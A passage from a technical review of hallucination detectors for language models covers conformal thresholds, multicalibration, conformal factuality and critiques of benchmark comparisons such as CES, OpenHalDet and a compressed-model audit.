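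To test whether such associations depend on frequency in the training data, they further trained three models on facts about 50 pairs of invented people. The two people in each pair shared some facts, and the experiment varied how often one of these facts appeared with each person. The more uneven the split, the more strongly that fact led the models to prefer the person it had appeared with more often.

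Their detector looks for keywords with this kind of influence. It blanks out each keyword in turn and measures the change in the model's preference between its own answer and an alternative. It then removes an influential keyword and repeats the process with the rest. If the original answer was wrong, removing a misleading keyword often shifts the model towards the right answer. If the original answer was right, removing a helpful keyword tends to leave the model undecided. A classifier trained on labelled answers turns these changes into a score.

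The table shows the mix of errors in four benchmarks alongside AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B's answers. ScientistQA questions ask which of two scientists fits a description, DROP questions require counting or arithmetic based on a passage, and GSM8K consists of school maths problems. MiniCheck compares answers with reference material.

| | ScientistQA | TriviaQA | DROP | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong knowledge (share of errors) | 5% | 48% | 9% | 7% |
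| Knowledge deficit | 43% | 37% | 24% | 21% |
| Context distraction | 35% | 11% | 57% | 47% |
| Unstable inference | 15% | 2% | 10% | 20% |
| Keyword removal (AUROC) | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Best probe on hidden states | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| MiniCheck, comparing both answers | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

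MiniCheck was given the scientists' full profiles on ScientistQA, so its score of 0.99 is much less impressive. The other ScientistQA results fit the theory fairly well. Among questions where a separate test showed that the model had learned the relevant facts, context distraction accounted for 57% of errors. Keyword removal reached 0.91 on these questions, while semantic entropy reached only 0.52.

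Keyword removal had its highest AUROC, 0.95, on TriviaQA, well ahead of MiniCheck. This breaks the pattern, because only 11% of TriviaQA errors are context distraction and almost half are wrong knowledge, so evidence should work best and keyword removal should do poorly. Keyword removal may have done well because it has advantages unrelated to the kind of error. It is trained on labelled answers, which SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy are not, and it also receives an alternative answer for comparison. In a separate test on TriviaQA, a version without the alternative scored 0.90, compared with 0.97 for the full method.

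The GSM8K figures are hard to interpret because of how Tong and colleagues tested for knowledge. They gave the model the calculations from the reference solution without the results and asked it to complete them. A model that can do this but repeatedly fails the original problem counts as distracted by the context. But working out which calculations to do is most of the difficulty in a word problem, so many of these errors may be ordinary failures of reasoning. That would also help explain why removing keywords works less well on GSM8K.

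They describe the four categories as patterns of behaviour rather than proven causes, and caution against comparing the percentages across benchmarks, since the knowledge tests differ. Wrong knowledge and context distraction together make up 40% of the errors on ScientistQA, 54% on GSM8K, 59% on TriviaQA and 66% on DROP. Entropy is a doubtful signal for these errors, although some may still have high entropy, because a model that gets a question wrong six times out of six may give six different answers.

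Combining detectors helps with some mixtures of errors. On GSM8K, keyword removal scored 0.73 and SelfCheckGPT scored 0.78, while combining them scored 0.82. Combining them did not improve the score on ScientistQA.

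## Setting thresholds with guaranteed error rates

Researchers often call the choice of a threshold "calibration", but they use the same word for two other things:

- **Estimating a reference distribution.** This is what Villani and colleagues mean by it. The calibration set provides F0, and the result is a score with no threshold attached.
- **Fixing a threshold for a chosen false alarm rate.** The calibration set shows how high faithful outputs tend to score, so the user can pick a threshold that flags, say, 5% of them.
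- **Turning scores into probabilities.** In this sense, a detector is calibrated if 80% of the outputs that it scores at 0.8 are hallucinations.

A detector can produce well-calibrated probabilities and still rank outputs badly. Cherif measured calibration and ranking for six detectors on 600 answers by four small models. Cherif calculated calibration error by sorting the answers into ten bins by score and averaging the gap between each bin's mean score and its actual share of hallucinations. Semantic entropy had the lowest calibration error, 0.083, but its AUROC was 0.527, close to the 0.5 expected from random ranking. A detector based on agreement between sampled answers had a larger calibration error, 0.372, but a better AUROC, 0.638.

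A program can be well calibrated without being able to tell hallucinations from other answers. About 57% of the 600 answers were hallucinations, so a program that gave every answer a score of 0.57 would have almost no calibration error but an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance.

The result for semantic entropy also depends on a correction that someone using the detector without labels would not have known to make. Semantic entropy originally gave slightly higher scores to correct answers than to hallucinations, so Cherif replaced each score s with 1 − s. This raised the AUROC from 0.473 to 0.527 and also changed the calibration error, since a score of 0.2 became 0.8.

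### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value compares a new output's score with the scores of whole outputs that the oracle has labelled faithful. If there are n of these calibration outputs, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1).

Suppose 3 of 99 calibration outputs score at least as high as the new output. Then p = (1 + 3)/100 = 0.04.

The extra 1 stands for the new output. If that output is faithful and comes from the same source as the calibration outputs, it is one of 100 faithful outputs and is equally likely to have any rank among them. Its p-value is 0.04 or lower only if it ranks in the top four, which happens 4% of the time, or less often if scores tie. Flagging every output with p ≤ 0.05 therefore gives a false alarm rate of at most 5%. In this example, those are the outputs that score above the fifth-highest calibration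 score.

The argument requires the scores to be exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. Random draws from one stream of questions, answered by one model with fixed settings, meet this condition. If users start asking harder questions after calibration, faithful answers may score higher and cause more false alarms.

The guarantee doesn't depend on any other property of the scores. The tokens within an output don't have to be independent, although the theorem for the calibrated entropy score (CES) assumes they are. Using CES as the score would give it the valid p-value it lacks, provided that the outputs used to build F0 were not reused as calibration outputs.

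The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the detector can tell hallucinations from faithful outputs. A detector that returned random numbers would satisfy it, flagging 5% of faithful outputs and 5% of hallucinations. A p-value of 0.04 does not mean that the output has a 4% chance of being faithful, because that chance also depends on how common hallucinations are.

Small calibration sets cause two problems. With n calibration outputs, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the 5% rule can't flag anything when n is below 19. The 5% limit also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 99 outputs and no ties, about one set in ten would give a threshold whose actual false alarm rate is above 8%.

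When different kinds of output have different typical scores, a single limit can hide large differences between them. *GridAnchor* (2026), a system for checking AI agents that manage energy systems, therefore keeps a separate calibration set for each of six kinds of claim, such as those about load, voltage and storage. The false alarm limit then applies to each kind separately, but this requires enough labelled examples of all six.

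*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) calibrates on hallucinated outputs instead, which controls the detection rate but not the false alarm rate. With 99 labelled hallucinations, flagging every output that scores at least as high as the tenth-lowest of them would catch at least 90% of new hallucinations on average.

### Testing several scores at once

*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2026) combines several scores in one test, because any single score can fail on a particular model or task. The method samples 20 answers to each question and computes seven scores from them. Five are variants of semantic entropy. The others are lexical similarity, which measures word overlap between the answers, and a "spectral" score, which roughly counts the different meanings among them.

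The test then works as follows, where K is the number of scores and α is the highest acceptable false alarm rate:

1. Compute a conformal p-value for each score, using calibration questions labelled faithful.
2. Sort the K p-values from lowest to highest.
3. Flag the question if, for any j from 1 to K, the j-th lowest p-value is at most (j/K) × α / ((1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)).

The number ε is a safety margin for the limited size of the calibration set. If ε is ignored, a flag with seven scores and α = 0.10 requires the lowest p-value to be at most 0.0055, or the second-lowest to be at most 0.0110, or the third-lowest to be at most 0.0165, and so on up to 0.0386 for the highest. Moderate evidence from several scores can therefore trigger a flag, just as strong evidence from one can. For example, if the three lowest p-values were 0.012, 0.015 and 0.016, the third would meet its threshold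 although the first two would not meet theirs.

The limits are strict because with seven tests there are seven chances of a false alarm. If the scores were independent, flagging a question whenever any p-value was below 0.10 would flag 52% of the faithful ones. The scores are not independent, because they all come from the same 20 answers. The statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli showed that dividing the limits by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K controls the false-alarm rate however the scores depend on one another.

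With a large enough calibration set, the theorem guarantees a false alarm rate of at most α for all but a small share, δ, of possible calibration sets. This guarantee is stronger than a limit that holds only on average. The required size depends on α, δ, ε and K, but not on the model or the task.

Most of the experiments used 1,000 calibration questions, which is too few for a strong guarantee. Under the paper's condition, with seven scores and α = 0.10, no choice of ε gives more than about 80% confidence. Reaching 80% would require ε to be about 4.5, and a single score could then trigger a flag only by exceeding all 1,000 calibration scores.

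The experiments did not apply the theoretical limits either. In the first version of the paper, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) state that they chose the coefficient α / ((1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)) empirically to meet the required false alarm rate. The 2026 version omits this statement but still reports detection rates at a false alarm rate of 10%. These figures show how well the combined scores separate the two groups of questions, but not whether the theoretical limits would have kept false alarms below 10% without tuning.

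The table gives some of the 2026 detection rates at that false alarm rate. The spread is the standard deviation over ten random calibration sets, so it does not include the effect of changing the questions or the model:

| Model and dataset | Combined test | Best single score | Worst single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 86.5% ± 0.6 | 86.5% ± 0.3 | 58.3% ± 4.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CoQA | 74.2% ± 0.4 | 72.1% ± 0.7 | 37.1% ± 0.5 |
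| Llama-3.1-8B, HaluEval | 74.9% ± 0.6 | 69.4% ± 0.8 | 36.9% ± 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, CoQA | 40.7% ± 2.4 | 58.1% ± 2.1 | 1.4% ± 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 44.2% ± 4.8 | 63.9% ± 3.9 | 0.8% ± 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 18.2% ± 3.2 | 32.7% ± 2.7 | 0.2% ± 0.0 |

The combined test protects against picking a bad score, but it is not always the best choice. Averaged over all models, datasets and labelling rules, its AUROC was 0.894, compared with 0.875 for the best single score and 0.872 for simply averaging the scores. It did worse on long answers and maths problems. Correct solutions to a maths problem can take different steps, which most of the scores count as inconsistency, and including these scores made the combined test perform worse.

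AUROC is a poor guide to thresholds. For example, lexical similarity had an AUROC of 0.86 for Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, but it detected no hallucinations when false alarms were limited to 10%. This is probably because more than 10% of the questions answered faithfully were tied at the highest score, so any threshold would flag either too many of them or nothing.

The high AUROCs partly reflect how Li, Magesh and Veeravalli label the questions. An answer fails if its word overlap with the gold answer is 0.3 or lower. On CoQA and TriviaQA, a question counts as faithful only if at least 18 of its 20 answers pass, so one with 17 passing answers counts as hallucinated. The minimum is 16 on HaluEval and 14 on GSM8K. Most answers to a faithful question therefore resemble the gold answer, and so resemble each other. The scores measure this similarity between answers. On HaluEval, lowering the minimum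 from 18 to 14 reduced the combined test's AUROC for Mistral-7B from 0.92 to 0.87.

### Probabilities that hold within groups

A user who wants to know how likely a particular answer is to be wrong needs a probability, which a limit on false alarms does not provide. Even probabilities that are right on average can be misleading. Suppose a detector assigns a 0.3 probability of being wrong to 100 answers about sport, of which 10% are wrong, and to 100 answers about medicine, of which 50% are wrong. Overall, 30% are wrong, so the detector is calibrated, but it understates the risk of error in the medical answers.

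Calibrating each subject separately would fix this example, but groups often overlap. An answer can be both medical and long, and it needs a single probability that suits both groups. Multicalibration requires the probabilities to be approximately right within every group at once. Valentin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs*, were early users of it for hallucination detection:

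1. Convert each question and answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. Sort the pairs into clusters, allowing a pair to belong to more than one.
3. Measure the calibration error in each cluster.
4. Adjust the scores in the cluster with the largest error, then measure all the clusters again, because the adjustment also affects any that overlap with it.
5. Stop when every cluster's error is below a chosen limit.

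They then combined several calibrated scores using logistic regression, a simple model that learns a weight for each score from labelled outputs. They measured the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome (1 or 0), where lower is better. On TriviaQA answers by Mistral-7B, the best single detector scored 0.143 and the combination 0.111. On three other datasets, the combination improved on the best single detector by less than 0.01.

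Calibration could not make a weak detector accurate. On TriviaQA, a calibrated detector based on perplexity had a Brier score of 0.203, only slightly better than the roughly 0.214 that comes from predicting the average rate for every answer. When Valentin and colleagues turned its scores into yes-or-no verdicts, 68.9% were correct, the same as giving every answer the more common label.

Multicalibration covers only the groups that someone defines or an algorithm finds. If the groups are based on subject matter, for example, the probabilities could still be wrong for answers about recent events. Multicalibration also needs labelled outputs from each group, and Valentin and colleagues used 80% of their data for calibration.

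### Task-specific thresholds and abstention

*HALT-RAG* (Goswami and Kurra, 2025) checks whether a source text supports an output, using a detector calibrated separately for each task. It splits the source and the output into windows of 320 tokens and runs two models that recognise support and contradiction on each pair of windows. It then combines their results with simple measures of length and word overlap. All these measurements are the same for every task, but each task has its own classifier to turn them into a probability.

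They also chose a separate threshold for each task. The rule was to maximise F1 while keeping precision at 70% or more. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are hallucinations, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate. HALT-RAG can also abstain when it is uncertain, leaving those outputs to a person. The false alarm rates below, and the detection rates with abstention, are worked out from the published figures:

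| | Summaries | Question answering | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.377 | 0.395 | 0.421 |
| Precision | 71% | 98% | 71% |
| Detection rate | 85% | 97% | 78% |
| False alarm rate | 34% | 2% | 32% |
| Precision, abstaining on about 10% | 80% | 99.8% | 78% |
| Detection rate, abstaining on about 10% | 77% | 96% | 67% |

With a minimum precision of 70%, HALT-RAG still flagged a third of the faithful summaries. Precision was high because half of the test summaries were hallucinated. If only 10% were hallucinated and the true and false positive rates stayed the same, precision would fall from 71% to 22%.

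Abstention substantially raised HALT-RAG's precision. However, HALT-RAG also caught a smaller share of the hallucinations among the outputs it still judged, which suggests that part of the gain came from flagging outputs less readily, not just from removing doubtful cases.

HALT-RAG's calibration errors were very low, between 0.005 and 0.013, but Goswami and Kurra appear to have measured them on the same predictions they used to fit the calibration curves, so errors on new data would probably be larger. They tested the system only on HaluEval, where the sources are clean and relevant, and describe it as adapted to each task rather than universal.

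### Filtering claims instead of flagging answers

A long answer may contain nine true claims and one false one, so rejecting all of it wastes the true ones. Conformal factuality, which Mohri and Hashimoto introduced in 2024, removes doubtful claims and keeps the rest. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A program splits each answer into claims and scores how well supported each one is. For every calibration answer, it finds the lowest cut-off at which all the remaining claims are true. With 99 calibration answers and a target of 90%, it uses the 90th-lowest of these cut-offs for new answers.

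The guarantee follows from the same ranking argument as the conformal p-value. If a new answer is exchangeable with the calibration answers, there is at least a 90% chance that every claim left in it is true. This limits the errors that get through, whereas a false alarm limit restricts how often faithful outputs are flagged. Conformal factuality can delete any number of true claims, and an answer with no claims left counts as a success. Chen and colleagues found that strict targets often produced empty answers.

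They also broke the exchangeability condition on purpose. When they set the cut-off using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers by the much smaller Qwen3-4B, the share of answers with only true claims could fall below the target, most clearly on maths problems. The same happened when they replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration answers brought the share back up to the target, but left many more answers empty.

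### What carries over to a new setting

All of these procedures can run on any model or task with suitable scores and labels, but their thresholds transfer much less well. Even a small change in settings can invalidate a threshold. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested a related method that returns a set of options for each multiple-choice question and should include the right one 90% of the time. The tests ran eight small models at a sampling temperature of 0.5 with their weights compressed to four bits. When the method was calibrated under the same settings, its sets included the right option 90.2% of the time. When it was calibrated on the same models at other temperatures or levels of compression, that rate fell to 63.9% on average and 50.8% in the worst case.

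Doula and Mühlhäuser did not test hallucination detectors, but entropy is also sensitive to temperature. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1 have probabilities of about 0.99 and 0.01 at a temperature of 0.5, and their entropy drops from 0.33 to 0.07. If the detector uses probabilities computed after the temperature adjustment, a threshold calibrated at a temperature of 0.5 could raise many false alarms at a temperature of 1. One remedy they examine is to calibrate under every setting that might be used and keep the highest threshold. This would keep a hallucination detector's false alarms within the limit under each of those settings, but the detector would miss more hallucinations.

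Some thresholds also depend on how common hallucinations are. Cherif chose thresholds that maximised F1 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where 93% of the answers were hallucinated. Averaged over the six detectors, these thresholds gave an F1 of 0.82 on Natural Questions, where 74% were hallucinated, but only 0.06 on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, where 2.5% were. Flagging every answer would have given 0.85 and 0.05, so the thresholds mostly reflected how common hallucinations were in TruthfulQA.

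A threshold based on the false alarm rate does not have this problem because it depends only on the scores of faithful outputs, but it needs enough of them. Only 14 of the 200 TruthfulQA answers were faithful, so the lowest possible conformal p-value would be 1/15, or 0.067, and a 5% limit on false alarms would flag nothing.

Mixing tasks in the calibration set is only a partial solution. When Li, Magesh and Veeravalli calibrated on a mixture of CoQA and TriviaQA, the combined test's AUROC on each dataset changed by less than 0.003. The ranking was therefore stable, but the false alarm rate on each dataset may still shift, because the limit applies only to the mixture as a whole. A 10% limit on an even mixture would allow 16% on one dataset and 4% on the other.

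The guarantee also depends on the oracle, because a false alarm is a flag on an output that the oracle labels faithful. For Llama-3.1-8B on CoQA, word overlap labelled the answers to 63% of the questions as hallucinated, while a judge model labelled 84%. The judge therefore labelled as hallucinated more than half of the answers that word overlap labelled faithful. A threshold that flags 10% of the answers that are faithful by word overlap could flag a very different share of those that are faithful by the judge. The same procedure works for a new definition of hallucination, but the calibration set has to be relabelled and the threshold recomputed.

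## Detector comparisons across models and tasks

A threshold often stops working when the model or task changes, but a detector might still rank outputs well in the new setting. Three comparisons from 2026 test this. Villani and colleagues compared the calibrated entropy score (CES) with other detectors on questions and maths problems. OpenHalDet covers more kinds of task, and a small audit tests models compressed to run on a phone or laptop. In all three, the top-scoring detector varies with the model and task, although many of the differences between detectors are too small to rank them reliably. None includes a model released in 2026.

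### The CES benchmark

Villani and colleagues ran ten models on eight datasets, for a total of 80 model-dataset pairs. Six models are open, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. The other four are OpenAI models reached through an API: GPT-4.1, its mini and nano versions, and GPT-4o-mini. Each model answered about 500 questions per dataset, or 300 for SVAMP.

In every cell they ranked 17 detectors by AUROC, then averaged each detector's ranks over the 80 cells. A detector that was neither better nor worse than the rest would average 9. These are some of the leading results:

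| Detector | Average rank | Median AUROC | Extra answers per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel language entropy (three versions) | 6.16 to 6.65 | 0.647 to 0.651 | 10 |
| CES without labels | 6.29 | 0.653 | 0 |
| Embedding regression | 6.92 | 0.665 | 10 |
| CES with labels | 7.03 | 0.653 | 0 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 8.20 | 0.652 | 0 |

CES's strongest result is that it performs about as well as kernel language entropy, which needs ten extra answers and a second model to compare their meanings. But length-normalised entropy, the mean token entropy, also needs neither, and its median AUROC is only 0.001 lower than that of CES. The gap between them in average rank, about two places, looks bigger because the detectors' AUROCs are so close that a gain of 0.01 can move one up several places.

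The paper describes CES as statistically indistinguishable from the methods that sample extra answers. Its Nemenyi test treats two detectors as different only if their average ranks differ by at least 2.78. The best average rank was 6.16, so any detector with an average rank under 8.94, including mean entropy, is also indistinguishable from the best.

A more sensitive test, which compares two detectors cell by cell, favours CES over mean entropy. The median advantage in AUROC was 0.007, so CES correctly orders about seven more pairs in every thousand. By a count from the paper's tables, CES had the higher AUROC in 57 of the 80 cells. It scored higher on DROP with all ten models, but lower on GSM8K with three of the four OpenAI models. The advantage looks real but small. The test probably overstates how certain this is, because the cells share models and questions.

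Perplexity and mean entropy have the same AUROC to three decimal places in all 80 cells of the tables. They should give different results, because perplexity uses only the probability of the token that the model wrote. The most likely explanation is that the code calculated perplexity from the mean entropy, in which case the benchmark contains no true perplexity result. A third entry is also a version of mean entropy.

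Near-copies like these distort the overall figures. CES won 67% of its pairwise comparisons, but beating mean entropy in a cell could count as three wins, and beating the labelled version of CES counted as another win.

**Open and closed models.** CES and the standard version of kernel language entropy each won 40 cells. CES won 19 of the 48 cells with open models and 21 of the 32 with OpenAI's models.

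One possible reason is that the OpenAI models give more consistent answers, which leaves less variation for sampling methods to measure. With GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, the version of semantic entropy that counts samples had an AUROC of 0.479 and a standard error of only 0.005. These figures would be consistent with the ten samples agreeing on every question GPT-4.1 got wrong and disagreeing on about 4% of those it got right.

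The tasks that suited CES also differed between the two groups. These are its median AUROCs (BioASQ is a set of biomedical questions):

| Dataset | Open models | OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| CoQA | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| DROP | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| GSM8K | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| NQ-Open | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| SQuAD | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| SVAMP | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.63 |

TriviaQA ranked among the top two datasets for open models but among the bottom two for OpenAI's. Across the eight datasets, the correlation between the open-model and OpenAI results is −0.49.

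However, the two groups of models also differed in other ways, any of which could have contributed to the pattern. The OpenAI models answered a separate random draw of questions, a different judge labelled their answers, and only their top 20 token probabilities were available. They also sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.7, while the open models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. (Elsewhere the paper states that all its main experiments used greedy decoding, which contradicts its table of settings.)

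Embedding regression came first in 32 cells, more than any other detector. CES and P(True) each came first in nine. The paper doesn't describe embedding regression with its other baselines, but the detector uses sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Its name suggests a model fitted to labelled answers. If so, it may partly learn which questions the tested model tends to get wrong, rather than what a wrong answer looks like.

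It was also unreliable, with an AUROC of 0.86 with Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA but 0.46 with GPT-4o-mini on GSM8K. In 21 cells it ranked tenth or lower among the 13 detectors in the detailed tables, which is why its average rank is only fifth.

**P(True)**, which asks the model whether its own answer was correct, was barely better than chance with the open models, where its average AUROC was 0.51. With the OpenAI models it averaged 0.71, compared with 0.67 for CES. With GPT-4o-mini, it came first on six of the eight datasets and reached 0.85 on BioASQ. The results table in the main text omits P(True), so it shows CES as the best detector for GPT-4o-mini on BioASQ, with 0.70. P(True) needs a second call to the model, but one short call takes much less compute than generating ten extra answers.

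The prompt may explain the poor results with open models. Li and colleagues tested a similar method that lets the model write out an evaluation before giving its verdict. This method scored 0.88 with Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, whereas P(True) scored 0.45 with the closely related Llama-3-8B in the CES benchmark.

Some AUROC estimates are too noisy to interpret. CES had an AUROC of 0.545 with GPT-4.1 on SVAMP, but the standard error was 0.084, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.38 to 0.71. Low hallucination rates make this worse. At 4%, the lowest rate in the benchmark, 500 answers contain only 20 hallucinations.

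Using the same answers for calibration and evaluation probably made little difference to CES. If 500 answers have ten tokens each, removing one answer changes F0 by at most about 0.002 at any point. But the benchmark does not test whether a reference distribution still works when the questions change.

The short answers are a more serious limitation, since many people use language models to write reports or long solutions. Villani and colleagues leave long answers to future work. The newest models they tested date from April 2025, and users report that some newer ones no longer return the token probabilities that CES needs.

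### OpenHalDet

Li and colleagues tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets, including summaries, code, tool calls and reading comprehension questions in many languages. They used four main models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. For each model, every detector scored the same answers, and GPT-4o-mini labelled all the answers with the same prompt. This removes many of the differences in set-up that make published AUROCs hard to compare.

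The table shows the best AUROC for each task and model, and the level of access that the winning detector needed:

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Internal, 0.82 | Internal, 0.78 | Internal, 0.81 | Internal, 0.78 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | Internal, 0.80 | Internal, 0.70 | Internal, 0.79 | Internal, 0.84 |
| Summaries | Internal, 0.68 | Text-only, 0.70 | Internal, 0.67 | Internal, 0.67 |
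| Maths | Internal, 0.84 | Internal, 0.79 | Probability, 0.77 | Probability, 0.83 |
| Science | Internal, 0.81 | Internal, 0.81 | Internal, 0.79 | Internal, 0.81 |
| Code | Internal, 0.72 | Probability, 0.77 | Probability, 0.65 | Internal, 0.69 |
| Tool calls | Internal, 0.93 | Internal, 0.88 | Internal, 0.90 | Internal, 0.88 |
| Multilingual reading | Text-only, 0.74 | Probability, 0.80 | Internal, 0.72 | Internal, 0.75 |

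Detectors with internal access won 25 of the 32 comparisons, and some of their losses were tiny. On code with Llama-3.2-3B, for example, they lost by 0.0001.

Li and colleagues put more weight on the averages for each family of detectors, which are much closer. With Llama-3.2-3B, the probability detectors averaged 0.665, the text-only detectors 0.661 and the internal detectors 0.659. However, a user picks a single detector, and scores within a family can differ widely. For this model, the internal average includes both MIND, a classifier that reads an answer's hidden states, at 0.75 and CCS at 0.57. CCS looks for a direction in the hidden states that gives consistent verdicts on two contrasting versions of an input. But comparing only the top scorers favours internal detectors, because there are eight of them, more than in either other family.

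**What internal access adds.** Averaged over all 17 datasets, the best internal detector beat the best probability detector by 0.04 to 0.07, depending on the model. Some of that gain may come from training on labels. SAPLMA, MIND and PRISM (another classifier on hidden states) all trained on labelled answers from each dataset, so they could learn the judge's standard on the task they were tested on. The text-only and probability detectors did not train on labels.

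The benchmark's summary of methods lists MIND as unsupervised and a probe called SEP as trained to predict semantic entropy. But according to the implementation notes, Li and colleagues trained both on hallucination labels.

Internal detectors that need no training did worse. EigenScore, which measures how widely the hidden states of sampled answers spread out, averaged between 0.61 and 0.65, below the best probability detector for every model. Training on labels was not enough by itself either, since ICR Probe, another trained probe, averaged only about 0.6. Training a classifier on token entropies with the same labelled answers could separate the value of internal access from the value of labels. Even if internal access proved useful in that test, a trained classifier might still fail on a new task.

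Sampling five extra answers per question made detection about a hundred times slower in the timings and often did not improve it. With three of the four models, perplexity had a higher average AUROC than every text-only or probability detector that samples extra answers, although the margin was less than 0.001 with Qwen3-8B. With the fourth model, Llama-3.2-3B, the best sampling detector averaged 0.69 and perplexity averaged 0.66.

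The benefit of sampling depended on the task. With Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity and the best sampling detector both scored 0.71 on question answering. On science questions, perplexity scored 0.51, while the version of SelfCheckGPT that measures similarity between answers scored 0.74. On code, perplexity scored 0.54, while word overlap between sampled answers scored 0.72.

The Qwen3-8B results may not properly test the detector that averages likelihoods over sampled answers. Its AUROC was exactly the same as perplexity's on 13 of the 17 datasets, probably because the samples' probabilities were missing, in which case the code uses those of the original answer.

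Semantic entropy did surprisingly badly, averaging between 0.58 and 0.62, compared with 0.79 in the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues. Li and colleagues used five samples and a different model to compare meanings, but their weighting of the samples may explain more of the gap. They weighted each sample by the probability of its whole sequence. If one long answer has a log-probability of −20 and another has −30, the first gets about 22,000 times as much weight, so the score is close to zero even if the two answers contradict each other.

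The CES benchmark supports this explanation. On GSM8K, where answers include working, semantic entropy computed by counting samples beat the weighted version with all ten models. Counting samples, or dividing each log-probability by the answer's length, would avoid the problem.

**Larger models.** Li and colleagues also ran Llama-3.3-70B on seven of the datasets. On those seven, two text-only detectors changed places as the models got larger:

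| Average AUROC on seven datasets | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Word overlap between sampled answers | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

Word overlap was the best detector for the smallest model, while stated confidence, which also takes far less compute, was the best for the largest. Testing only one of these models would therefore suggest the wrong detector for the other. The three models come from different releases, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

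OpenHalDet reports no AUROCs below 0.5, although weak detectors should sometimes fall below it by chance. This is because Li and colleagues used the full test set to decide whether a high or a low score meant hallucination, as an appendix explains. A detector with an AUROC of 0.40 would therefore appear as 0.60. Villani and colleagues fixed the direction in advance and report an AUROC of 0.404 for P(True) with Llama-2-13B on DROP, which would become 0.596 under OpenHalDet's rule.

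Choosing a detector's direction after seeing the test results inflates AUROC most on small test sets. HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, had only 33 test answers for Llama-3.2-3B, and the published AUROCs imply that 10 had one label and 23 had the other. With its direction chosen this way, a detector that returned random numbers would average an AUROC of about 0.59 on those answers. On TriviaQA, with 1,964 test answers, it would average about 0.51.

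At least one test set seems to have been even smaller. For Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several documents, all the AUROCs are values that would arise from 64 pairs of hallucinated and correct answers, which could mean eight answers of each kind. The model's evaluation of its own answers scored 0.97 on this set, which is much less impressive with so few answers.

Choosing the direction afterwards barely changes the scores of detectors that score around 0.8. It mainly makes useless detectors look weakly useful, so the gap between the best and worst is probably wider than it appears in the tables.

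### Two small models on a small budget

Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, tested four detectors on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, with the weights compressed to four bits as they often are on phones and laptops. Each model answered 200 TriviaQA questions without any source text, and gave five extra answers to each for the sampling detectors. These are the AUROCs, with 95% intervals in brackets:

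| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, adjusted for length | 0.718 (0.573 to 0.838) | 0.887 (0.815 to 0.946) |
| Word overlap between answers | 0.836 (0.746 to 0.908) | 0.873 (0.767 to 0.965) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 (0.499 to 0.859) | 0.892 (0.798 to 0.964) |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.723 (0.543 to 0.883) | 0.856 (0.720 to 0.960) |

Semantic entropy ranked last with Llama and first with Qwen. The rank correlation between the two models' results is −0.80, and Mittal and Mittal conclude that the ranking "actively inverts".

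The data are too limited to show that, because only 12 of Llama's answers and five of Qwen's counted as correct. Each of Qwen's five correct answers accounts for a fifth of its AUROC, so moving one from the highest score to the lowest could change the result by 0.2. The four detectors' results for Qwen differ by at most 0.036. Accuracy this low may also mean that the labelling rule, which is based on exact matches and word overlap, rejected some correct answers.

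The correlation is also weak evidence because it is based on only four detectors. Of the 24 ways to order four detectors, four have a correlation of −0.80 or lower with any given ranking, so two unrelated rankings would be at least this opposed one time in six.

OpenHalDet includes the same Llama model on TriviaQA, with almost ten times as many answers as the audit. SelfCheckGPT scored 0.845, word overlap 0.825 and semantic entropy 0.791. All three scores fall within the audit's intervals, so the audit is not good evidence that compression changed the detectors' ranking.

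Mittal and Mittal recommend word overlap as a low-compute alternative that does as well as the other sampling methods. It avoids the extra model that compares meanings, which could matter on a device with little memory. But it still needs the five sampled answers, which take up nearly all of the running time.

The advice to retest detectors on the model that will be used is sensible, even though the results reported with it do not establish a new ranking. Two hundred questions may be too few for this test if the model gets nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong.

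### What a fair comparison needs

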